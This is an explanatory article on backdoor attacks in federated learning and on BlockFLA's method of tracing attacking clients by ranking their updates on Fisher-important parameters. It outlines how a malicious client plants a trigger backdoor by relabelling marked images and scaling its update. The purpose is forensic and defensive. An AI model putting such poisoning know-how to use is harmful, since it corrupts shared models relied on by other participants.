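# Finding Backdoor Attackers in Federated Averaging by Ranking Clients' Contributions to Backdoor Parameters

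## Federated averaging, backdoors and the question of who planted one

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each owner, who might be a phone user, a hospital or a bank, takes part through a program called a client. A central server sends the current model to the clients, the clients train it further on their own data, and the server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the approach and its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, which hold photographs and typed text that people have good reason not to upload.

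The server never sees the clients' training data, so it cannot check them. A client that trains on doctored data can teach the shared model a hidden rule, known as a backdoor, and nobody can read that rule directly from the long list of numbers the server receives. By the time someone discovers the backdoor, dozens or hundreds of clients may have contributed to the model, and any of them could be responsible. In *BlockFLA*, Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2020) proposed narrowing the search by finding the parameters on which the backdoor most depends, measuring how much each client changed them, and ranking the clients by the result.

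### One round of federated averaging

A neural network computes its answers from a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. The network in the BlockFLA experiments has about 1.2 million of them. Let $w_t$ stand for the full set at the start of round $t$. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ then makes a few passes over its own data, nudging the parameters after each small batch in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. It ends with its own weights $w_t^k$ and returns the difference, $\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$, which is its update. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model:

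$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N_t}\sum_{k\in S_t} n_k\,\Delta_t^k$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $N_t$ is the total number held by all the clients in the round, so clients with more data get more weight. With $\eta = 1$, the value used in the BlockFLA experiments, the new model is the weighted average of the clients' models.

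Suppose three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples send updates of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.05 for the same parameter. The weighted average is (20 − 30 + 30)/1,000, so the parameter rises by 0.02. If the first client falsely reports 1,000 examples, the parameter rises by about 0.105, roughly five times as much. For this reason, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give every client the same weight in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences. They also found that published studies use different versions of FedAvg.

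Clients train locally for many steps per round because communication is the bottleneck. In one of the image experiments by McMahan and colleagues, FedAvg reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds, while ordinary training needed 99,000 steps, each of which would require a round of communication in a federated setting. Training this way makes an investigator's job harder because each update combines everything the model learned from a client's data in that round, and a malicious client usually trains on plenty of ordinary data alongside the doctored examples.

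### Dogs, horses and a plus sign

A backdoor makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer on certain inputs and behave normally on the rest. Desai and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Their attacker wants the model to classify a dog as a horse whenever the picture has a five-by-five-pixel plus sign in its top left corner. The plus sign is the trigger, dog (the true class) is the base class, and horse is the target class.

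To plant the backdoor, a malicious client adds the plus sign to dog pictures in its own dataset, relabels them as horses, and trains as prescribed. Its update moves the model towards classifying marked dogs as horses. Honest clients have no marked pictures, but training on their ordinary dog pictures counteracts the backdoor by teaching the model to recognise a dog whatever is in the corner. The model learns the backdoor if the malicious client's influence outweighs this effect over enough rounds.

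Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, distinguish artificial triggers, such as a patch added to an image, from semantic ones, which are natural features such as a car's green paint. An attacker who controls a client's software can also tamper with more than the data. The early paper *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) assumes the attacker controls the whole local training process of one or a few participants. Attackers commonly multiply the finished update by a constant so that it outweighs the others.

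The usual check on a model is its accuracy on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. This check does not expose the backdoor, because no validation picture carries the plus sign. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), two of whom also worked on BlockFLA, measured the effect of the same dog-to-horse attack in a slightly earlier study, *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*. They trained a model with 40 clients, first with all of them honest and then with four malicious. Overall validation accuracy was 79.0% without the attack and 79.4% with it. Accuracy on unmarked dogs fell from 89.4% to 87.5%, while the share of marked dogs that the model classified as horses rose from 6.6% to 88.6%.

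The two-point drop in accuracy on ordinary dogs is too small to raise suspicion, and in practice nobody has an attack-free run of the same training to compare it with. The attacker also has good reason to keep the drop small because, as Fenaux and colleagues point out, nobody deploys a model whose accuracy has visibly suffered. Ozdayi and colleagues could see the backdoor only because they had designed it. They took the dogs from the validation data, added the plus sign, labelled them as horses and tested the model on them.

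### Evenly and unevenly spread data

How well any method picks out a malicious client depends on how much the honest clients differ from each other. In the simplest case, the data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that the examples are spread over the clients at random, so each client holds a fair sample of the whole. Data on real phones are nearly always non-IID, meaning they depart from this pattern, because one person photographs dogs and another photographs food.

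Researchers using a standard dataset have to create the unevenness themselves. McMahan and colleagues sorted a set of handwritten digits by label, cut it into 200 pieces and gave two pieces to each of 100 clients, so that most clients had only two of the ten digits. In one of their experiments, a network needed 18 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when the digits were IID, and 173 rounds with the same settings when they were divided this way.

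Most later work uses a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of proportions that add up to one. A single number, the concentration $\alpha$, controls how uneven they are. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew a separate mix of classes for each client. Every client gets the same mix as $\alpha$ grows very large, and each has only a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) describes another version, which draws each client's share of each class in turn. Desai and colleagues also split the data this way, with a concentration of 0.5. In this version, clients also differ in how much data they hold, so the weights $n_k$ in the averaging rule vary too.

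CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of horses. If they are split over ten clients with a concentration of $\alpha = 0.5$, each client receives 10% of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A given client has roughly a 23% chance of receiving fewer than 50 horse pictures and an 8% chance of receiving more than 1,500. With $\alpha = 100$, the standard deviation would be under one point, and the split would be close to IID.

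*Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) describes 0.5 as severe imbalance. Dao and colleagues, who criticize inconsistent experiments, note that other researchers have used 0.2 or 0.9. Two methods reported to succeed on "non-IID data" may therefore have been tested on quite different problems.

### Limiting harm, excluding clients, finding the culprit

Some defences only limit the damage a bad update can do. The server may shrink any update above a fixed size and add a little random noise, or replace the average with a median. *FAROS* (2026) classes such methods as robust aggregation and notes that they make no explicit attempt to identify malicious clients. Ozdayi and colleagues' method checks each parameter separately and reverses the server's step wherever too few clients agree on its direction. In the dog-to-horse test, it cut the backdoor's success rate from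 88.6% to 9.0% and lowered overall accuracy by about two points. This helps the model's users, but it doesn't identify the four malicious clients, who can try again.

To exclude bad clients during training, the server must judge each update before averaging it with the others. FedMAST, presented in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), for example, reduces each update to 28 numerical features and classifies it from those. The server sees the updates but not the clients' data, and it normally doesn't know what the trigger looks like. It can also reduce a client's influence without excluding the client. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) presents a defence for drones that learn to recognise faked GPS signals, which gives each client a trust weight and lowers it for a round if the client is under mild suspicion.

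BlockFLA instead aims to identify the attackers after the backdoor has been discovered. Desai and colleagues argued that attackers had already broken some proposed defences and that nobody could guarantee the rest, so it made sense to be able to find attackers later and fine them, in the hope of deterring others. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents its method, FLForensics, as a complement to defences during training. The harm may already be done by this stage, but the investigator knows something about the backdoor, is in no hurry, and can examine many rounds at once if somebody kept the updates.

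### How to judge a list of suspects

Both exclusion and later identification produce a list of suspects, which we can judge with three measures. Precision is the share of clients on the list who are malicious. Recall is the share of all malicious clients who are on the list. The false positive rate is the share of all honest clients who are on the list. Some papers report the false negative rate, which is one minus recall.

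With each client counted once per round, the GPS defence flagged all 72 appearances by compromised clients and one of the 288 by honest clients. Its recall is therefore 100%, its precision is 72 out of 73, or 98.6%, and its false positive rate is about 0.3%.

Jia and colleagues tested FLDetector, an earlier method that looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, on CIFAR-10 with 20 malicious clients among 100. It did poorly against one common attack, with a false positive rate of 53.8% and a false negative rate of 85%. This means it flagged 43 honest clients and three attackers, a precision of under 7%. Flagging clients at random would have averaged 20%.

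When attackers are rare, many of a method's accusations can be false even if its false positive rate is low. If 10 clients in 1,000 are malicious, a method that catches all 10 and wrongly accuses 1% of the others will accuse about 10 honest clients, so about half of its accusations will be false. With a ranking, the investigator chooses how many of the top clients to accuse. Accusing more clients can raise recall but never lower it, and it usually lowers precision. If the investigator accuses exactly as many clients as there are attackers, precision and recall are equal, because for each attacker missed, one honest client is accused.

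A defence that misses an attacker leaves it free to attack again, and one that wrongly excludes an honest client loses that client's data for training. *FedSurrogate* (2026) criticises existing defences for high false positive rates that lower the model's accuracy when clients' data differ. Where an accusation carries a fine, as in BlockFLA, a wrongly accused participant also loses money.

### The ranking idea

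Desai and colleagues' method relies on the fact that only malicious clients have examples in which a marked dog is labelled a horse. In rounds when the model gets better at the backdoor, the attackers' updates should therefore change the parameters that matter most for it by more than honest updates do. The investigator uses marked dogs to identify those parameters, measures the size of each client's update on them, averages the sizes over those rounds, and ranks the clients from largest to smallest. The clients at the top are the suspects, and how many are included depends on the assumed number of attackers. An honest client can rank high, because parameters that help turn a marked dog into a horse may also help the model recognise ordinary horses. A client with 1,500 horse pictures could therefore change them a lot without attacking. Jia and colleagues found that honest clients with many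 examples of the target class do look guilty on a related score. A malicious client can also rank low, for instance because it attacked in only a few of the rounds it joined, or because honest clients' updates vary so much that its own does not stand out.

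## The evidence an investigation needs

To rank clients by how much they changed the backdoor parameters, an investigator needs records that ordinary federated averaging doesn't keep. Once the server has averaged a round's updates, it no longer needs them and can delete them. Desai and colleagues assume that their investigator, an honest participant they call the verifier, has the backdoored model, the trigger, the base and target classes, some clean validation data, and every update the clients sent during training.

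### From a wrong answer to a poisoned validation set

The backdoored model is easy to obtain because it is the one in use. Clean validation data are often available too, because the server may already keep a validation set to decide when to stop training. The verifier needs only the base-class examples from that set, which here are the ordinary dogs.

The trigger is harder to obtain. Somebody first has to notice a wrong answer and suspect an attack. Jia and colleagues suggest that a user may notice because the error disrupts an application that relies on the model, or that an automatic detector may flag the input. If the model classifies a marked dog as a horse, the answer reveals the target class and the picture shows the base class. But one picture doesn't show which of its features is the trigger, or whether the same feature would also make the model classify a cat as a horse. Several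 such pictures may be enough to reconstruct the trigger, though existing methods for this were developed for models trained on data held in one place. The verifier can test a guess by adding the pattern to clean pictures of dogs. In the experiment described earlier, the plus sign worked on most dogs, so a wrong guess should be obvious.

Some later methods need only one misclassified input and others need no trigger, but they still need individual clients' updates. The strongest of the five assumptions is that the server logged these updates. An investigator can search for the trigger after the attack is discovered but cannot recover deleted updates, so someone must decide to keep them before anyone has reason to suspect an attack.

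The verifier replays the training to find out when the backdoor took hold. This requires the updates, the starting weights, the list of clients in each round, and the number of examples the server credited to each client.

### Hashes on a public chain

A log is useful evidence only if nobody can alter it unnoticed. BlockFLA protects its log with two blockchains, which are append-only databases that many computers copy and check. One is a public chain open to anyone, and the other is a private chain that admits only approved members and collects and averages updates in place of the server.

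In each round, a client sends its update to the private chain and the update's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint, to the public chain. Changing a single bit of the update produces a different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash. If there is a dispute, the private chain recomputes the hash from its stored copy, and the verifier compares the result with the public record.

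Only the hash goes on the public chain, because that chain is slow and everyone can read it. In Desai and colleagues' tests, recording a hash on a public Ethereum test network took between 35 and 75 seconds. Uploading 300 million parameters took 64 seconds on their private chain and more than 1,300 seconds using the same operations on Ethereum software.

A matching hash proves that the stored update is the one the client committed to at the time. It doesn't show whether the update was harmful, because a client that trains on marked dogs and hashes the result correctly will always pass the check. A mismatch could mean that the client submitted a false hash or that someone tampered with the stored copy. BlockFLA penalises the client for a mismatch, which is fair only if the private chain's records are trustworthy.

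BlockFLA also keeps the updates in encrypted cloud logs, and a participant who suspects a client receives a one-time link to that client's log. This doesn't suit the ranking method well, because replaying the training requires every client's updates, and one client's contribution score means little without the others' scores. The verifier would need all the logs, or the private chain would have to replay the training itself, a possibility Desai and colleagues mention.

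### How much there is to store

The model in BlockFLA's larger test has about 1.2 million parameters, each stored as a four-byte number, so one update takes 4.8 MB. With 10 clients in each of 200 rounds, the log holds 2,000 updates and takes up 9.6 GB, while the hashes take up 64 kB. BlockFLA writes each update to both the private chain and the cloud, so the real total is at least twice as large. The table shows the size of a single copy in this test and in some hypothetical larger ones.

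| Parameters | Clients per round | Rounds | Updates | One copy of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 9.6 GB |
| 1 billion | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 8 TB |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 800 TB |

A group of hospitals or banks could afford 8 TB. Storage becomes a serious obstacle when thousands of phones train a large model.

Jia and colleagues reduce the storage needed by saving updates only in certain rounds, which they call check points, along with the global model at the start of each. Saving every tenth round of BlockFLA's larger test would take about 1.1 GB. However, detection improves with more check points, and if a client attacked only between them, the log would contain none of its malicious updates.

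Keeping only the sign of each change would shrink the log 32-fold, to 300 MB, but would make the contribution score useless. If every change counts as +1 or −1, all clients' updates have the same size on 1,000 backdoor parameters: √1,000, or about 31.6. BlockFLA can also run signSGD, a training method in which clients send only signs, but Desai and colleagues left detecting attackers in that setting to future work.

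### When the server sees only sums

Some federated systems prevent the server from seeing individual updates by using secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum. In one common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.05 for one parameter. A and B share the number 7, A and C share 3, and B and C share 4. A sends 0.2 + 7 + 3 = 10.2, B sends −0.1 − 7 + 4 = −3.1, and C sends 0.05 − 3 − 4 = −6.95. The three numbers add up to 0.15, the correct total, so the server can still train the model. But it cannot work out a client's update from the number that client sent, so it cannot calculate anyone's contribution score.

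Clients could perhaps keep their own updates, publish the hashes, and hand over the updates only if a backdoor was discovered. But a malicious client could hash a harmless update and send a masked harmful one, unless the system also required it to prove that the two matched.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise based on group testing, a technique for finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples. The server puts the clients into overlapping groups, runs secure aggregation within each group, and tests each group's combined model. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 another. If only the first group's model does badly, the result clears clients 2, 3 and 5 and leaves 1 and 4 as suspects. If both do badly, client 2 may be the only attacker, or each group may contain a different one. More groups narrow down the possibilities.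 Because the tests are sometimes wrong, FedGT combines all the results to estimate how likely each client is to be malicious.

In their main experiments, Xhemrishi and colleagues placed 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four. A server might try to isolate a client by adding and subtracting the group sums, so they chose groups for which no such combination involves fewer than four clients. This gives each client the same privacy as secure aggregation among four clients.

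In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, five of the 15 clients relabelled their horse images as deer. Without a defence, the model classified nearly 40% of horses as deer. One version of FedGT reduced this to 18.3%, and another, which flags clients more readily, reduced it to 5.3%. Both were less successful at identifying the attackers: the published error rates, averaged over tests with different numbers of attackers, imply that the first version misjudged about 2.6 of the 15 clients and the second about 4.1.

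On skin-lesion images, which varied more between clients, FedGT excluded some honest clients with unusual data. The attack then succeeded less often than when the researchers removed exactly the malicious clients. Excluding an honest client can therefore help the model, but in an investigation it would be a false accusation.

These attackers mislabelled ordinary pictures of horses, so the damage showed up on ordinary pictures. A trigger backdoor barely affects how a model classifies such pictures, so a server that tests the groups on clean data would probably miss it. FedGT can use other tests, so an investigator who knew the trigger could test the group models on pictures of dogs that contain it, provided someone had kept the group sums. FedGT's computation also grows exponentially with the number of groups, and Xhemrishi and colleagues intend the method for fewer than 50 clients.

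Repeating the group tests helps much more when clients' data are alike. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025) measured this in *Detect & Score* using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. With five attackers among 15 clients and IID data, testing in every round raised FedGT's score from 0.58 to 0.96. On non-IID data with a concentration of 0.5, the value used for BlockFLA, the score rose only from 0.44 to 0.50. A simpler rule, which gives clients points according to how their groups compare with others, reached 0.84. The attackers in these tests shifted all their labels by one class, which is much cruder than a backdoor.

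Repeated tests may also weaken privacy. Late in training, a client's model changes little between rounds, so a server could combine sums from different groupings in neighbouring rounds almost as if they came from the same round.

### What stored updates can reveal

Systems hide updates because an update can expose the data used to compute it. In a gradient inversion attack, an attacker reconstructs training examples from a client's gradient, which describes how to change the parameters to lower the loss. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94–100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large image collection, by only observing one round of honest training.

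Their attack targets FedSGD, in which each client computes a single gradient per round. A FedAvg update combines many training steps, which makes reconstruction harder. In BlockFLA's larger test, a client with an average share of the data would take about 80 steps before sending its update. An attacker can still simulate this local training on candidate pictures and adjust the pictures until the resulting update matches the real one. *NL-SME* (2025) proposes a shortcut that avoids the simulation. FedAvg therefore does not guarantee that updates are anonymous.

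A log of the whole training reveals more about a client's data than one update does. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that some attacks exploit information leaked over several rounds. Clients in BlockFLA's larger test took part in 20 rounds on average, so the log would hold about 20 updates from each. For as long as the log exists, it would also be vulnerable to any better attack invented later.

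BlockFLA's public hashes pose little risk, since nobody can recover the parameters from a hash. The dispute procedure is more worrying because it lets an accuser download the accused client's updates. The accuser forfeits a deposit if the accusation fails, but a dishonest participant could accept that loss to see a competitor's updates.

### Recent audit systems

In *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026) survey work on accountability and conclude that the field lacks systems that combine accountability with privacy and resistance to attack. Most of the recent systems discussed here check whether clients or servers followed the rules, but these checks don't establish who planted a backdoor.

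*AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) keeps BlockFLA's basic design, with hashes on a blockchain and the updates elsewhere. In a run with 200 clients and 12 rounds, the stored files took up 144.9 MiB and the hashes 0.163 MiB. An auditor can fetch a round's updates, average them again and check the result against the hash of the published model, which would expose a server that had averaged them wrongly. But AuditFL assumes that the storage system will supply files only during the relevant round, while a backdoor investigation might begin months later. Balla and Lalis also say that it isn't a complete defence against poisoning or loss of privacy.

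*TrustChain* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) also monitors the aggregator, in a system where participants take turns averaging. It measures the statistical dependence between the new model and the median of the clients' updates, and rejects the model if the dependence is unusually low. This guards against a dishonest aggregator, but finding malicious clients requires other methods.

Other designs differ in who may see the updates. In *FL-OA* (2026), the server forwards them to an outside auditor, who compares them with an update trained on clean data, so a second organisation has access to everyone's updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux and Mármol Campos, 2026) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The proofs take minutes to produce and check. With them, outsiders can check that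 the aggregator excluded unusual updates by the agreed rule and averaged the rest correctly, but outsiders cannot rank the clients because they never see the updates.

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) also hides the clients' identities. Each client splits its update between two servers, which together check that it isn't too large without either seeing the whole update. If a client sends an oversized update or submits twice in one round, a committee can link the fault to that client's earlier ones without learning its name. A second committee can help identify the client only after a set number of faults. *VeilFL* explicitly doesn't address harmful updates that stay within the size limit, so an attacker could plant a backdoor through small updates and remain anonymous.

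## Finding the parameters the backdoor depends on

Once the verifier has the logged updates and a working trigger, it finds out which of the model's 1.2 million parameters the backdoor depends on. No single parameter stores the rule about plus signs, so Desai and colleagues take pictures that activate the backdoor and calculate how sensitive the model's loss on those pictures is to each parameter.

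### From marked dogs to a list of parameters

The verifier builds a poisoned validation set of marked dog pictures labelled "horse". CIFAR-10's test set would provide 1,000 dog pictures for this. The model's loss on the poisoned set is the backdoor loss. For one picture, the usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to "horse". This is about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so the backdoor loss falls as the model learns the backdoor.

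The verifier then replays the training and calculates the backdoor loss after every round. Whenever it has fallen, the verifier calculates the importance of each parameter in the new global model:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of marked dogs, $\ell_n$ is the loss on the $n$-th of them, and $w_i$ is the parameter. The expression in brackets is the gradient, the rate at which the loss on that picture changes as the parameter increases. The values $F_i$ are called the empirical Fisher diagonal because they form the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix. The κ parameters with the highest $F_i$ are the backdoor parameters for that round. The verifier recalculates the list each round, so it can change.

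The calculation takes fairly little computation. In BlockFLA's larger test, it would require at most 200,000 single-picture gradients (1,000 marked dogs in each of 200 rounds), compared with about 5 million for the clients' own training.

### Why a large squared gradient signals importance

If a parameter increases by a small amount δ, the loss on a picture changes by about δ times the gradient. Squaring this change and averaging it over the pictures gives $\delta^2 F_i$. A small change to a parameter with a large $F_i$ therefore strongly affects how likely the model is to classify marked dogs as horses.

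The measure is best known from continual learning, which trains a network on new tasks without letting it forget old ones. A popular method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to each parameter in proportion to its Fisher value on the old task. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, derives the empirical Fisher from the sensitivity argument above, as a first-order measure of how much a change to the parameters would alter the loss on each old example. *FedFIbOS* (2026) uses the same measure in federated learning to choose which part of a model each client should train. Its server also averages the values over rounds to reduce noise, which an investigator could do as well.

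Suppose a model has five parameters and the poisoned validation set contains two marked dogs, A and B.

| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on A | 0.1 | −2.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient on B | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Squared gradient on A | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Squared gradient on B | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Average of the squares, $F_i$ | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

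With κ = 2, the backdoor parameters are 2 and 4. Raising parameter 2 by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02 on A and 0.01 on B. The same change to parameter 5 has no effect on A and raises the loss on B by only 0.002.

Parameters 1 and 3 tie at 0.05, but an attacker training on both pictures would change parameter 1 twice as much in its first step. That step moves each parameter in proportion to its average gradient, which is 0.2 for parameter 1 and 0.1 for parameter 3. They tie because $F_i$ equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance between pictures, which is 0.04 + 0.01 for parameter 1 and 0.01 + 0.04 for parameter 3. The diagonal can therefore give a high value to a parameter that an attacker has little reason to change, if raising it reduces the loss on some marked dogs and increases it on others.

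A common programming shortcut avoids this. Van de Ven (2025) points out in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that popular software libraries add up the gradients of a whole batch of examples before squaring them. If a parameter's gradients on two pictures are +2 and −2, the formula above gives it a value of 4, while the shortcut gives it zero. In the five-parameter example, the shortcut still ranks parameters 2 and 4 highest, but it puts parameter 1 above parameter 3. The shortcut may suit an investigation better than the exact formula because it more closely reflects what an attacker's training would change. Van de Ven urges researchers to state which version they use, but Desai and colleagues don't give a formula, so it is unclear which version produced their results.

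### The robust learning rate experiment

The idea of using these values to study a federated backdoor came from Ozdayi and colleagues, who used it to explain why their defence worked. The defence, described earlier, is called the robust learning rate because it sets the server's learning rate separately for each parameter:

$$\eta_i = \begin{cases}\eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_{k\in S_t}\mathrm{sgn}(\Delta^k_{t,i})\right| \ge \theta\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

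If eight of ten updates raise a parameter and two lower it, the sum of their signs is 6. With a threshold θ of 4, the server applies the average update as usual. If the split is six to four, the sum is 2, and the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction. When a few attackers try to change a parameter that honest clients have no common reason to change, the sum will usually fall below the threshold.

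In a test with ten clients, one of them malicious, and IID data, the defence reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0% and validation accuracy from 93.4% to 92.9%. It also removed a backdoor that was already working every time when Ozdayi and colleagues switched the defence on at round 41. By round 124, the backdoor had stopped working. With a copyright logo as the trigger, however, the backdoor still succeeded 98.7% of the time until the researchers also added a little random noise to the updates.

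To see what the defence was doing, they calculated the Fisher diagonal twice after each round, both times on the same marked pictures. First they labelled the pictures with the target class and took the 100 most important parameters for the attacker's mapping. Then they labelled them with the base class and took the 100 most important parameters for the honest mapping. The defence moves some of these parameters so as to lower the loss and others so as to raise it. In the attacker's list, $S_1$ is the set of parameters moved to lower the loss and $S_3$ the set moved to raise it. $S_2$ and $S_4$ are the corresponding sets in the honest list. Ozdayi and colleagues then defined

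$$I_{\text{adv}} = \lVert S_1\setminus S_2\rVert_2 - \lVert S_3\setminus S_4\rVert_2, \qquad I_{\text{hon}} = \lVert S_2\setminus S_1\rVert_2 - \lVert S_4\setminus S_3\rVert_2$$

and called $I_{\text{hon}} - I_{\text{adv}}$ the net influence. The notation $S_1\setminus S_2$ means the parameters in $S_1$ that are not also in $S_2$. The paper writes the norm of a set of parameters, which presumably means the overall size of that round's changes to them. If the four norms, in the order in which they appear above, are 0.6, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, then $I_{\text{adv}}$ is 0.5, $I_{\text{hon}}$ is 0.2 and the net influence is −0.3, which means the attacker is winning.

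In the plots, net influence was positive with the defence and negative without it, and it was loosely correlated with the backdoor loss. Encouragingly, this suggests that even 100 parameters can partly capture the opposing effects of attackers and honest clients. But it is only modest support for accusing any particular client, since the experiment measured the combined effect of all the clients.

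BlockFLA applies the idea to each client's update, using a list ten times as long. It drops the honest mapping, so parameters that matter for both answers can stay on the list.

### How many parameters to keep

Desai and colleagues test only κ = 1,000, about 0.08% of the parameters. A list that is too long makes the attacker harder to identify. Suppose each client typically changes each parameter by 0.01, and a malicious client adds an unrelated change of 0.03 to 100 of them. The table shows the average size (L2 norm) of each client's update on lists that include those 100.

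| Parameters on the list | Honest client | Malicious client |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 1.2 million | 10.954 | 10.959 |

Measured on the shortest list of parameters, the malicious client's update is more than three times as large as an honest client's, but the difference almost disappears when all parameters are included. A list can also be too short, because with only ten parameters, honest clients' results vary more by chance and an attacker who knows the method could more easily avoid changing those parameters.

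An investigator could choose κ based on how concentrated the importance is. In the five-parameter example, parameter 2 accounts for 69% of the total importance and parameters 2 and 4 together account for 97%, so including a third parameter would add little. Desai and colleagues don't report what share of the total their 1,000 parameters accounted for.

The verifier can also check the list more directly by using the log to replay a round in which the backdoor loss fell, leaving the κ parameters at their old values. If the loss still falls almost as much, the list has missed most of what the backdoor depends on. Repeating the replay with κ randomly chosen parameters would show how much of the difference is due to the choice of parameters. The BlockFLA paper doesn't include a test of this kind.

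### The empirical Fisher and the true one

The empirical Fisher differs from the quantity statisticians call the Fisher information. The diagonal of the true Fisher is

$$F_i^{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p(y\mid x_n)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x_n)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

where $x_n$ is a picture and $y$ runs over all the classes. It averages over every possible label, weighted by the probability the model gives it, while the empirical version uses only the label in the dataset. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the empirical version isn't even an estimate of the true one, because its labels don't come from the model. They also show that it doesn't generally capture the curvature of the loss, which is what many researchers want from it. *New insights and perspectives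 on the natural gradient method* (2014) gives a similar warning.

An investigator still has a good reason to use the empirical Fisher, because it takes the attacker's target into account. The true Fisher doesn't depend on the dataset's labels, so relabelling marked dogs as horses wouldn't change it, and Ozdayi and colleagues' lists for the attacker's mapping and the honest mapping would be identical. The sensitivity argument for the empirical version also doesn't rely on curvature.

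Evidence from continual learning also suggests that the empirical version is a usable measure of importance. Van de Ven tested several versions with EWC on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. Final average accuracy was 84.9% with the exact true Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical one and 83.4% with the batch shortcut, compared with 69.5% without EWC. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that even the running totals of squared gradients that some training algorithms already keep worked much better than treating all parameters as equally important. But EWC spreads its penalty over the whole network, so it can work despite many errors about individual parameters, and these results don't establish that the top 0.08% are the right ones.

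### When the model has already learned the backdoor

Gradients shrink as the model becomes confident in the answer on the label. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, analyse this in the final layer, where the network calculates a score for each class as a weighted sum of features. The importance of a weight contributing to class $k$ is

$$F_{w_k} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p_k-y_k)^2\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^2\right]$$

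where $z_k$ is the score, $p_k$ is the resulting probability, and $y_k$ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others. As the probability of "horse" on a marked dog approaches 1, every $p_k - y_k$ approaches zero, and the importance vanishes with it.

This effect can be large enough to disable a method. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that when its Fisher values came from a fully trained model, the EWC penalty was only about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss and did nothing. Calculating the values earlier, after ten passes over the data, fixed this.

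A ranking is less vulnerable than a penalty, because it stays the same if all the values shrink by the same factor. But they shrink unevenly. Suppose the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.99 on 900 marked dogs and 0.1 on the other 100. The factor $(p-1)^2$ is 0.0001 for each of the 900 and 0.81 for each of the 100. If the pictures are otherwise similar, the 100 on which the backdoor fails account for 99.9% of the total importance. The verifier would then look at the parameters that could make the backdoor work on more dogs, which may not be the ones that make it work already.

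BlockFLA partly avoids this problem by recalculating the list throughout training. While the model is still learning the backdoor, most marked dogs produce large gradients, and the parameters with the largest average gradients are those a malicious client's training will change most. The lists from later rounds are less reliable.

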